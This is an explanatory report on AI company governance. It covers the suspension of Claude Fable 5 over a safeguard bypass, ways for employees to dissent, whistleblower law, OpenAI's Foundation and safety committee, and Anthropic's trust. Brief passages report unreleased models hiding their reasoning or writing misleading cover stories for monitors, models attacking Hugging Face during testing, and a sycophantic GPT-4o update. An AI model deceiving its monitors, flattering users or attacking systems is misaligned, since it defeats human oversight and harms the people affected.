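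A company may also delete a model years after obtaining the data used to train it. The AI company Clarifai obtained photos from the dating site OkCupid in 2014. It deleted 3 million of them, and the models it had trained on them, only in 2026, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The FTC had settled with OkCupid and did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

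### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a US government order took one of the newest frontier models out of service. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had also given selected cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On the evening of 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer, because it could not reliably check users' nationality.

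The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) made the cause clearer. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. No public evidence suggests that Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, asked for the suspension.

Anthropic obeyed the order but publicly disagreed with it. Market Realist's *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?* quotes the company's argument that a "narrow potential jailbreak", meaning a limited way around the safeguards, should not cause the recall of such a widely used model. The company argued that applying this standard to all developers would essentially stop them from releasing new models. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including its own less capable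 Claude Haiku 4.5.

If those tests are right, suspending Fable 5 denied attackers very little. Officials could still reasonably have worried that a method that exposed easy flaws might also expose serious ones, and a short suspension gave them time to find out. The restriction by nationality is harder to defend, because Americans can misuse a model too and the order shut out foreign employees who might have helped repair the safeguards.

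Outsiders also objected. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that researchers signed open letters asking for the models' return and that members of the House of Representatives from both parties asked for the order's legal justification. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic also promised to give government testers computing power for their research and earlier access to important new models.

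### Have a model's makers opposed its retirement?

No founder or research team appears to have publicly opposed the retirement of a frontier model on safety grounds. The Fable 5 dispute comes closest, but it concerned a temporary suspension by a government. Anthropic argued that the reported flaw was minor and the government's standard was unworkable, but it did not claim that withdrawing the model would make anyone less safe.

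Makers may have little reason to object when they also built the replacement and believe it is better. If the company keeps the old weights, it can easily reverse a mistaken retirement. Some makers may have objected privately.

A team could have sensible safety reasons to object to a model's retirement. Suppose a model behaves dangerously once in a million conversations. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations with it have about a 1% chance of seeing the problem. After 3 million customer conversations, the chance that it has happened at least once is about 95%. A developer with two years of reports may therefore know much more about an old model's rare failures than about its successor's. But people who want to misuse the old model have also had two years to learn about it, so familiarity does not always make it safer.

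An old model can also serve as a fallback. When Fable 5's filters block a request, Anthropic sends it to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's other models also stayed available during the suspension. OpenAI could undo its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it still had the previous version ready. A company that retires the old model on the day it releases the new one gives up this protection when it knows least about the new model.

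Removing a model from public use can reduce harm while preserving the evidence. If GPT-4o harmed people through its conversations, ending those conversations removes the danger, and researchers can still study the stored weights. They would need the exact version, standing instructions and any filters in use at the time to reconstruct what happened to a particular user. OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times without changing its name, so keeping only the last version would not be enough.

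The risk of theft is a stronger reason to delete a model if it could help someone build a biological weapon. But deleting it would do little to reduce the danger if the company kept a more capable successor on the same servers.

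## What can founders and employees do when they disagree?

Employees have no vote on whether their company releases or retires a model unless they sit on its board. They can argue with their managers, go to the directors, refuse to do the work, leave, or tell the public. Their influence depends mostly on how much the company needs them. The best machine learning researchers are so scarce that some received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 (Curi, 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*). Executives will listen to a researcher like that more readily than to a contractor who tests chatbots, even if the contractor has found the more serious problem.

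### Arguing inside the company

Arguing internally is the easiest way to object, but an executive can say no. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack got a reply about the release schedule. The warning also did not become public for some time. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), members of Congress later complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warning when it answered their questions about the attack in August.

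OpenAI's staff had more success in a campaign over political donations. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that opposes restrictive AI rules. At a tense meeting in May 2026, employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's links with the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June OpenAI said that it did not direct the group's activities. Some researchers welcomed the statement, but Transformer found that it did not mention that Lehane had advised on the group's creation.

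By the end of September, the Brockmans had dropped a plan to give another $25 million. Lovely (2026) credits the staff in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. Employees also told Curi that they had helped persuade OpenAI to support a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. But OpenAI attributes its policies to what it sees in its own technology, and growing public hostility to AI was pushing executives in the same direction anyway.

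The donation was an easy target for the campaign because Brockman could drop it without delaying a product or losing a customer. The campaign did not undo the first donation, and in October the group was still spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Researchers' warnings did contribute to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, but those warnings were backed by test results.

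### Going to the board

Directors can overrule a chief executive. A founder who is also a director can propose a vote, ask for the company's records and have an objection written into the minutes. Ilya Sutskever used his seat on OpenAI's board to help dismiss Sam Altman. A founder without a board seat, like any other employee, has to find a director who will listen.

Employees who go to the board risk angering the managers they bypass. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He says he was dismissed partly because he took concerns about the company's security to board members, an account Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press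 Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

An anonymous hotline, such as the one OpenAI's new board set up in 2024, reduces this risk. But managers can sometimes guess who reported a test result if only a few people knew about it. The directors also need a way to check the complaint without relying on the accused executives.

### Refusing to do the work

In 2018 Bloomberg reported that nine engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build a security feature that Google needed to win sensitive military contracts. Google postponed the feature. The same year, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage and published the AI principles that excluded weapons. Google has since dropped that exclusion and signed its classified Gemini contract despite new protests from staff. The earlier protests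 delayed this work by years, which gave Google time to hire other people and reverse its policy.

Refusing to work is an awkward tactic for safety staff, because if the people who test a model stop, the company may release it with less testing. Their refusal has more force if the company's rules require their approval for a launch. No researcher is publicly known to have stopped the release of a frontier model by refusing to work on it.

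California law forbids employers from punishing employees for refusing to take part in something illegal. An employee could therefore refuse to help write a risk report they knew was false, because the state's AI safety law, SB 53, prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risks. The protection would not cover refusing to work on a reckless but lawful release.

### Leaving and founding a rival

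Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, and the next year he and six other former employees founded Anthropic. They left because they thought OpenAI's leaders put commercial growth ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* says the founders cited concerns about governance. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

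By leaving OpenAI, Anthropic's founders gained much more control than DeepMind's founders ever got from Google. They could write their own charter and decide when to release their models. In 2022 they held back the first version of Claude, their chatbot, partly to avoid starting a race, and released it only after ChatGPT had come out. Anthropic also published its safety framework before OpenAI and Google DeepMind did.

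Training frontier models costs billions of dollars, and Anthropic became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors in order to pay for it. It later dropped its promise to pause, arguing that its competitors would not stop. Some of its researchers now make complaints much like those its founders made about OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 and suggested in his letter that the company found it hard to let its values govern its actions. After Anthropic's listing in November, Amodei promised not to speed up training or deployment without enough confidence in the models' safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine. The founders' share of the votes makes it easier for him to keep this promise, but he could also decide too soon that he has enough confidence.

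Sutskever tried to avoid commercial pressure altogether. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its only planned product was a safe AI system far more capable than people, so it would have no customers demanding annual upgrades and no deadlines like the one that shortened GPT-4o's tests. Investors valued the company at $32 billion in 2025, before it had sold anything, and they presumably expect a return. Gross left for Meta that summer, after Meta had reportedly tried to buy the company. Sutskever has also said that releasing AI gradually could be useful because people would see what it can do, so he may not keep to the original plan.

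Whether a departure makes the world safer depends on what happens at both companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company creates 10 units of risk while its critics work there and 11 after they leave. If their new company creates 5, the total rises from 10 to 16. Leaving then reduces overall risk only if the new company lowers the risk from other developers by more than 6 units, perhaps by sharing safety research or setting rules that those developers copy. A defender of Anthropic could reply that investors would otherwise have funded a less careful company. That may be true, but it can't be checked, because nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic.

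OpenAI also lost people who might have restrained it. Its board might have found a successor to Altman more easily in 2023 if the Amodeis had stayed. When Sutskever and Jan Leike left in 2024, OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team they had led. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who resigned around then, suggested that the company was sowing divisions among its teams (Fortune, 2024). Leike joined Anthropic, where he could continue his safety research without starting another competitor, but he no longer had any say at OpenAI.

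Threatening to leave can be more effective than leaving. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft (Fortune, 2023), and most did not have to leave.

### Speaking publicly

People who leave can talk more freely, unless they have signed away the right. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, a share in the company they had already earned, which for many was worth more than their salary.

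Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign the agreement, although this put at risk equity that made up most of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause allowing it to do so, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained the clause and had Altman's signature. OpenAI dropped the threat to take back equity and released most former employees from the agreements.

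OpenAI may never have needed to take anyone's equity, because people who feared losing it would have kept quiet. It is therefore impossible to know what the agreements kept from the public. In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees published an open letter asking developers to stop using such agreements and to let staff raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts.

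Two years later, after the Hugging Face attack, employees of several developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for slower AI development so that safety research could keep up. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who coined "pacing" in this sense, as writing that she and 1,385 others had signed. Her rough guess was that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers. The signatories asked the US government to act, so a chief executive could agree with the letter without giving anything up. But the letter also let worried employees see how many others agreed with them, which made it easier to speak up.

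Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees recognised the argument from their own conversations. "Jacob took the group chat public," one wrote. Staff at several companies then urged executives to pause development, and others formed the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to seek stronger safeguards. Executives worried that agreeing with rivals to pause could break competition law.

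Coxon gave up his job and his access to Anthropic's latest test results. His resignation got attention partly because it came days after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which gave the public evidence for his fears. Within days, Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier, and Altman told employees that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals. But both companies had already paused some training in August, so Coxon probably affected what the executives said in public more than what they did with their models.

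Most resignations have less effect. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 and warned in The New York Times that advertising in ChatGPT could encourage the company to make users more dependent on it. In October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in The Atlantic that developers should plan as carefully as nuclear power plant operators do. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security and improving its monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*), both of which it had been doing since the summer.

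Employees who disagree can speak anonymously and keep their jobs. On 24 November, Mills reported in Axios, based on more than two dozen sources, that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their executives would choose profits over safety. Several employees thought the executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were. Sources said that some unreleased models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them, and some insiders wanted to stop training new models entirely. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back models even if doing so harmed the company.

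With so many sources, Mills was probably not just reporting the complaints of a few isolated people. But readers cannot tell how many of the sources were employees, or how many colleagues disagreed with them. Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK. Employees who spoke directly to the public would lose the protection of anonymity.

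### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. They say the company punished them for their safety work with outsiders. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

All three had been pressing for more scrutiny of OpenAI's models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people look for signs of deception. In August, Balesni and colleagues proposed that developers agree not to build models that hide this reasoning. He discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also gave Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, a version without company secrets, and says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it. Greenblatt also worked on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact.

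On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the site's source. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

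OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak says the company told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says it accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says it cited her access to an executive's email. She had once needed it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it herself. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

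OpenAI said in a 9 October statement, reprinted by Financial Express, that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It also said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that their contact with outside evaluators was only part of the problem, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

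OpenAI had a real secret to protect. Even Anthropic, which gave METR's staff much the same access as its own employees, tells its employees not to share model designs with METR because of the risk of leaks. Disappearing messages make it harder to find out whether someone shared such a design. OpenAI may also have legal or privacy reasons for not publishing its evidence.

But the researchers' suspicion is reasonable. OpenAI fired three prominent internal critics on the same day. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI has not publicly identified any secret that the three revealed. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI's explanation is weakest for Wang, because the company told her that the reason was her access to an inbox and later said the access was not the problem.

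Balesni has suggested the less sinister explanation that exhausted and paranoid people ran a bad investigation (quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*). OpenAI could also have had valid grounds for dismissal and still been glad to lose its critics. On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. No court, regulator or independent investigator has publicly established who is right.

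Even if the dismissals were justified, they can discourage other employees. Korbak says former colleagues have become afraid to talk to outside evaluators, who depend on staff to explain what they are seeing. OpenAI says it agrees with the researchers' recommendations on outside assessment and on keeping models' reasoning visible. Korbak also wants clear rules for talking to auditors, which would protect both employees and OpenAI's secrets.

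### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting serious dangers, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. It covers employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that results in injury. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

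The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving something like a biological weapon or a model that escapes control. Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and must update them monthly on the investigation.

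Balesni, Korbak and Wang may well have been covered employees under SB 53 because they worked on safety. Balesni's conversation with a senior executive might be protected if he described a specific danger, but a general worry about future designs might not. The law does not protect conversations with METR or Greenblatt, posts on social media or interviews with journalists. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have fired the employee anyway.

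Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced a bill offering wider protection, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who report lawbreaking or serious dangers from AI to their employer, a regulator or Congress. They could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and an employment contract could not take these rights away. The bill does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. Casar's letter instead asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

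| Person reporting a danger | SB 53 | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher on staff | Covered if the job includes managing critical safety risks | Covered |
| Other employee who discovers a danger | Probably not covered, though older California law protects reports of lawbreaking | Covered |
| Founder who works for the company | Covered only if also an employee with the relevant safety duties | Probably covered as an employee |
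| Contractor | Not covered, unless a court finds that the person is really an employee | Covered |
| Outside director | Not covered | Probably not covered |

A founder who is also chief executive might have a claim under whistleblower laws if the board fired him for reporting a specific danger to the attorney general. He would have no claim merely because the board released a model against his advice, since these laws protect people who report dangers but don't let them decide whether a model is released. An outside director can demand the company's records and vote against a release, but shareholders can replace her, and her duty of confidentiality limits what she can tell the public.

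Neither law would clearly have protected Korbak's messages to METR, which is not a regulator and can examine a developer's systems only with the developer's permission.

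## Can a company's own charter protect safety decisions from investors?

An employee who reports a danger needs someone with the power to act on it, and directors who answer to investors may be reluctant to act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given power over their boards to people investors did not choose. At OpenAI, a charity appoints the directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board.

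### OpenAI's charity and its company

OpenAI completed a restructuring on 28 October 2025. Its nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and its business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. At that point the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

The OpenAI Foundation owns only 26% of the company but controls it because it alone holds a special class of shares, Class N. OpenAI agreed to the terms in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), who supervises charities in the state. The Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors, and can remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to sell the business, change its stated mission or, with a few exceptions, issue new shares that vote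 on directors. A hostile bidder like Elon Musk would still have to persuade the Foundation.

On most questions, the company's directors can balance the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity against stockholders' interests, as in any public benefit corporation. On safety and security, the charter requires them to consider only the mission, and they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". A director who votes to delay a model for safety therefore doesn't have to show that the delay will pay for itself. If a stockholder sued over the lost sales, the directors could respond that the charter barred them from considering those sales.

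The SSC is a committee of the Foundation, so the company's board cannot abolish it. The committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments and calls the SSC a "critical decision maker" on safety. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but may attend its board meetings.

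Critics of OpenAI's restructuring point out in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit previously managed the whole business and that its mission came before profit in every decision. OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit would govern any AGI, but that promise no longer applies. However, OpenAI's first plan, in December 2024, would have left the nonprofit with even less power, as a separate charity without control of the business. OpenAI abandoned that plan after the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened.

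The company's shareholders kept one way to put pressure on directors. Not For Private Gain found that a two-thirds vote can remove them, though shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share has one vote, removing a director without the Foundation's votes at the October 2025 stakes would have required the owners of about nine-tenths of the other shares, including Microsoft. The Foundation would then have chosen the replacements. Removal will become easier if the company sells new shares and the Foundation's percentage falls. At 15%, the owners of 78% of the other shares would be enough.

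### The same people on both boards

The Foundation's control is the strongest safeguard if its directors are independent of the company. When the restructuring finished, seven of its eight directors also sat on the company's board, an arrangement OpenAI said would "avoid fragmented governance". In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added two bank chiefs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. The announcements imply that, after one more appointment in September, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board.

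This overlap has a sensible rationale, since directors who regularly hear about the company's problems are harder to mislead than outsiders from a charity. But when the Foundation's board considers removing a company director, most of those voting are judging themselves or their close colleagues. Sam Altman is one of the nine, so he helps choose the directors who can dismiss him. Not For Private Gain warned that if directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to remove them would be "effectively meaningless".

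Vélez and Vince also run companies that are OpenAI customers, and OpenAI profiles both companies on its website. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the board itself decides who qualifies. Directors with both jobs must take annual training on their duties from the company's compliance officer and outside lawyers. They can learn from it which duty applies, but they will still have a reason to be loyal to the company.

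The Foundation has a financial interest in speed too. With a 26% stake, it would lose $2.6 billion on paper if a safety delay reduced the company's value by $10 billion. It also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares, which pays out if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. *Not For Private Gain* raised the concern that this could bias the SSC's decisions about releasing models. The mission-only rule should prevent that, but a director could sincerely believe that a richer charity would do more for humanity.

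OpenAI promised both states that within a year the OpenAI Foundation would have a second director who was not on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI acting as people intend. He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will step aside from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

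Christiano's appointment gave the Foundation the two directors that Delaware required. California's requirement is worded a little differently: "at least one current NFP director", besides the SSC's chair, must serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means a director in October 2025, Christiano does not qualify, and one of the directors on both boards should have given up the company seat. OpenAI had written that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only there. If "current" means a director at the deadline, OpenAI met the requirement. Neither reading is absurd, and there is no public sign that the attorney general objected. The stricter reading would have left one fewer person on both boards, but OpenAI's choice brought in somebody with much more knowledge of AI safety.

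### What the committee can find out

The SSC relies on the company for most of its information. Kolter is entitled to everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. This prevents the company from telling its own board about a danger without telling him. It doesn't help if management tells neither the board nor Kolter. In 2022, management didn't tell the directors about ChatGPT's launch, and they learned of it from social media.

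Not For Private Gain (2026), in a later assessment of the attack on Hugging Face, describes several points at which OpenAI could have acted sooner. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The company's tools for monitoring the models' reasoning were not running on those tests. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC before the attack. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but the committee can use its power to prevent a problem only if it is told in time.

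The SSC's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation could change this, because the California memorandum requires the company to give it staff and access to research and models without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation's directors may not have asked for investigators for the SSC, or may have done so without announcing it.

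### What counts as safety, and has the SSC stopped anything?

The mission-only rule applies to "safety and security issues", but OpenAI has not published a definition of that phrase. The SSC's detailed powers are in a September 2024 board document and a contract between the Foundation and the company, neither of which is public. A model that could help build a weapon is plainly a safety issue, but it is less clear whether the phrase covers OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, its lobbying, or a decision to bring back an older chatbot because subscribers miss it. If management can classify a question as commercial, directors may again weigh stockholders' interests, and the SSC may never see the question.

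The SSC oversees both the development and the release of models, but the strongest measure listed in the memorandum is halting a release, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. The committee might be able to order a pause in training as a safeguard, but the published terms leave this unclear.

Even when the rule applies, it does not always favour delay. Directors who believe people benefit from getting better AI quickly can vote for an early release purely for the sake of the mission. The rule forbids them from releasing a model early to make money, but an outsider would have trouble telling the two motives apart.

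The best evidence about the SSC's record is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model, that its requests for more data before final review had caused other delays, and that the company had not pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what management proposes. But Kolter did not name the models or say how long they were delayed, and a request that management accepts does not show whether the SSC could impose a halt on an unwilling chief executive. There is no public record of the committee doing that. By 11 September Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents, according to a TechCrunch report that InternetUA carried in Ukrainian.

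In September 2026, Not For Private Gain assessed 20 of OpenAI's commitments. It rated the company compliant on five, including the SSC's power to halt releases, and presumed compliance on eight more because nothing public suggested a breach. It found potential breaches of three: the mission-only rule, the duty to provide the Foundation with resources, and the promise of a mostly independent board. It also noted that OpenAI's safety framework, last updated in April 2025, still did not mention the SSC's authority to stop a release.

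The assessment is more persuasive about secrecy than about the mission-only rule. It inferred a potential breach of that rule largely from the security failures, but directors can think only of the mission and still make a bad mistake. Showing a breach would require knowing what the directors discussed. The assessment also criticised OpenAI for not yet having a second director outside the company's board. The Foundation appointed Christiano that month, though its announcement did not mention the assessment.

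### Who could have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

If Altman had wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra despite the problems OpenAI's researchers flagged, several people and bodies could have objected, but not all of them could have stopped him.

| Who could say no | Who can remove them | What is public about their part |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and the Safety Advisory Group, who can only advise | Presumably OpenAI's management | Researchers flagged the behaviour; the group's advice is not public |
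| Sam Altman, as chief executive | The company's board | OpenAI confirmed the cancellation but not who decided |
| The company's board | The Foundation's board; also a two-thirds vote of shareholders, within the yearly limit | No vote |
| The SSC | Presumably the Foundation's board | That it may oversee such decisions, but not what it did here |
| The Foundation's board | Its own majority, at least under the 2023 bylaws | Nothing |

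The SSC could have halted the release by itself. If it had, the nine directors who sit on both boards could probably have outvoted Kolter and Christiano and changed the committee's membership. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the SSC's authority, but the memorandum doesn't require notice before replacing the committee's members. A new chair would still have to stay off the company's board.

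The same nine people would probably not need to go that far. When OpenAI gave the SSC its present role in September 2024, Kolter served on it with Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, who have all since joined the company's board. If all three are still on the committee, Kolter and Christiano are a minority there.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic created its trust because the PBC form does not make directors accountable to the public, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. The trust holds Class T stock, which has no economic value but lets the trust elect directors.

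The trust has five seats, and trustees must have no financial stake in Anthropic. Under the rules the company published in 2023, they serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so investors have no vote on them. According to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, the trustees in October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist. One seat was vacant.

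*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trustees at first elected one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic stated in its prospectus that the trust's directors will make up a majority of the board, which means at least four of its seven seats.

The trustees cannot veto a model. Under the 2023 terms, they receive advance notice of certain important board actions, which is much less than access to the test results behind them. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If Dario Amodei wanted to release a model that the trustees thought dangerous, they would first have to persuade the directors they had elected. If that failed, they could replace those directors with people who would order a delay or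 dismiss him. This power is strong but slow, and Anthropic could release the model while the trustees were still looking for new directors.

The trust's margin on the board is also thin. If the trust elects four directors and the founders' votes decide the other three, the trust's directors can stop a release only if all four agree, assuming all seven vote. If one of them sided with the founders' three, the release could go ahead. DeepMind's founders had faced similar arithmetic with their proposed board of nine.

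### Who can overrule the trust?

Soon after Anthropic announced the trust, critics noticed that stockholders could change it. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published enough detail for anyone to judge how easily they could do so. Anthropic had described the provision as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, which only very large majorities of stockholders could use. That is reasonable for an untested body. But if the trustees' first use of their power had upset nearly all the investors, perhaps by holding back a valuable model, the investors might have taken that power away.

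Since Anthropic's listing in November 2026, a single Class F share has carried 50.1% of the general vote. Its seven founders control that share through a company called Founder LLC. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can decide how to use the share. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) notes that public shareholders can never outvote the founders. Anthropic also created Class E stock for employees, which votes only on a few matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

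If he is right, the trust is now better protected from outside investors than in 2023 but depends on the consent of Anthropic's people. This is reassuring if the main danger is a fund manager demanding faster growth, but less so if the founders want to release a model that the trustees oppose. The employees would then have the deciding vote, a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023. Many of Anthropic's employees are worried about safety and might use that vote to defend the trust, but many also own shares.

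The founders also have a financial interest in the company. Each holds between 241 million and 245 million ordinary shares, counting some options, worth about $27 billion at the stock's opening price of $111.50. They have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, but at that price each would still keep more than $5 billion. Because seven people share control, one reckless founder can't decide alone. But they have worked together closely for years, so they may be less likely to disagree than seven strangers.

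### What a public listing changes

A stock market listing brings in shareholders who can sell whenever they are disappointed, and it lets employees see every day what a delay may have cost them. It also requires disclosure, so Anthropic had to describe its share classes and warn investors that its mission could lead to decisions that hurt the share price. An investor who bought the stock after reading that warning will struggle to claim they were misled if the company holds back a model.

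According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups once most of the founders have left and their Class F share has lapsed. Each group will be elected in a different year for a three-year term. If the trust's Class T share were also gone, a hostile buyer with most of the votes would normally need two annual elections to replace four of the seven directors. The directors would still have to follow Anthropic's public benefit purpose, but nobody independent of the stockholders would choose them.

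Under Nasdaq's rules, the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which doesn't have to have an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. So a trust intended to make the board more independent of management has also allowed a manager to help choose candidates for the board. The trustees can reject her candidates for the board seats they fill, but they would have to find others.

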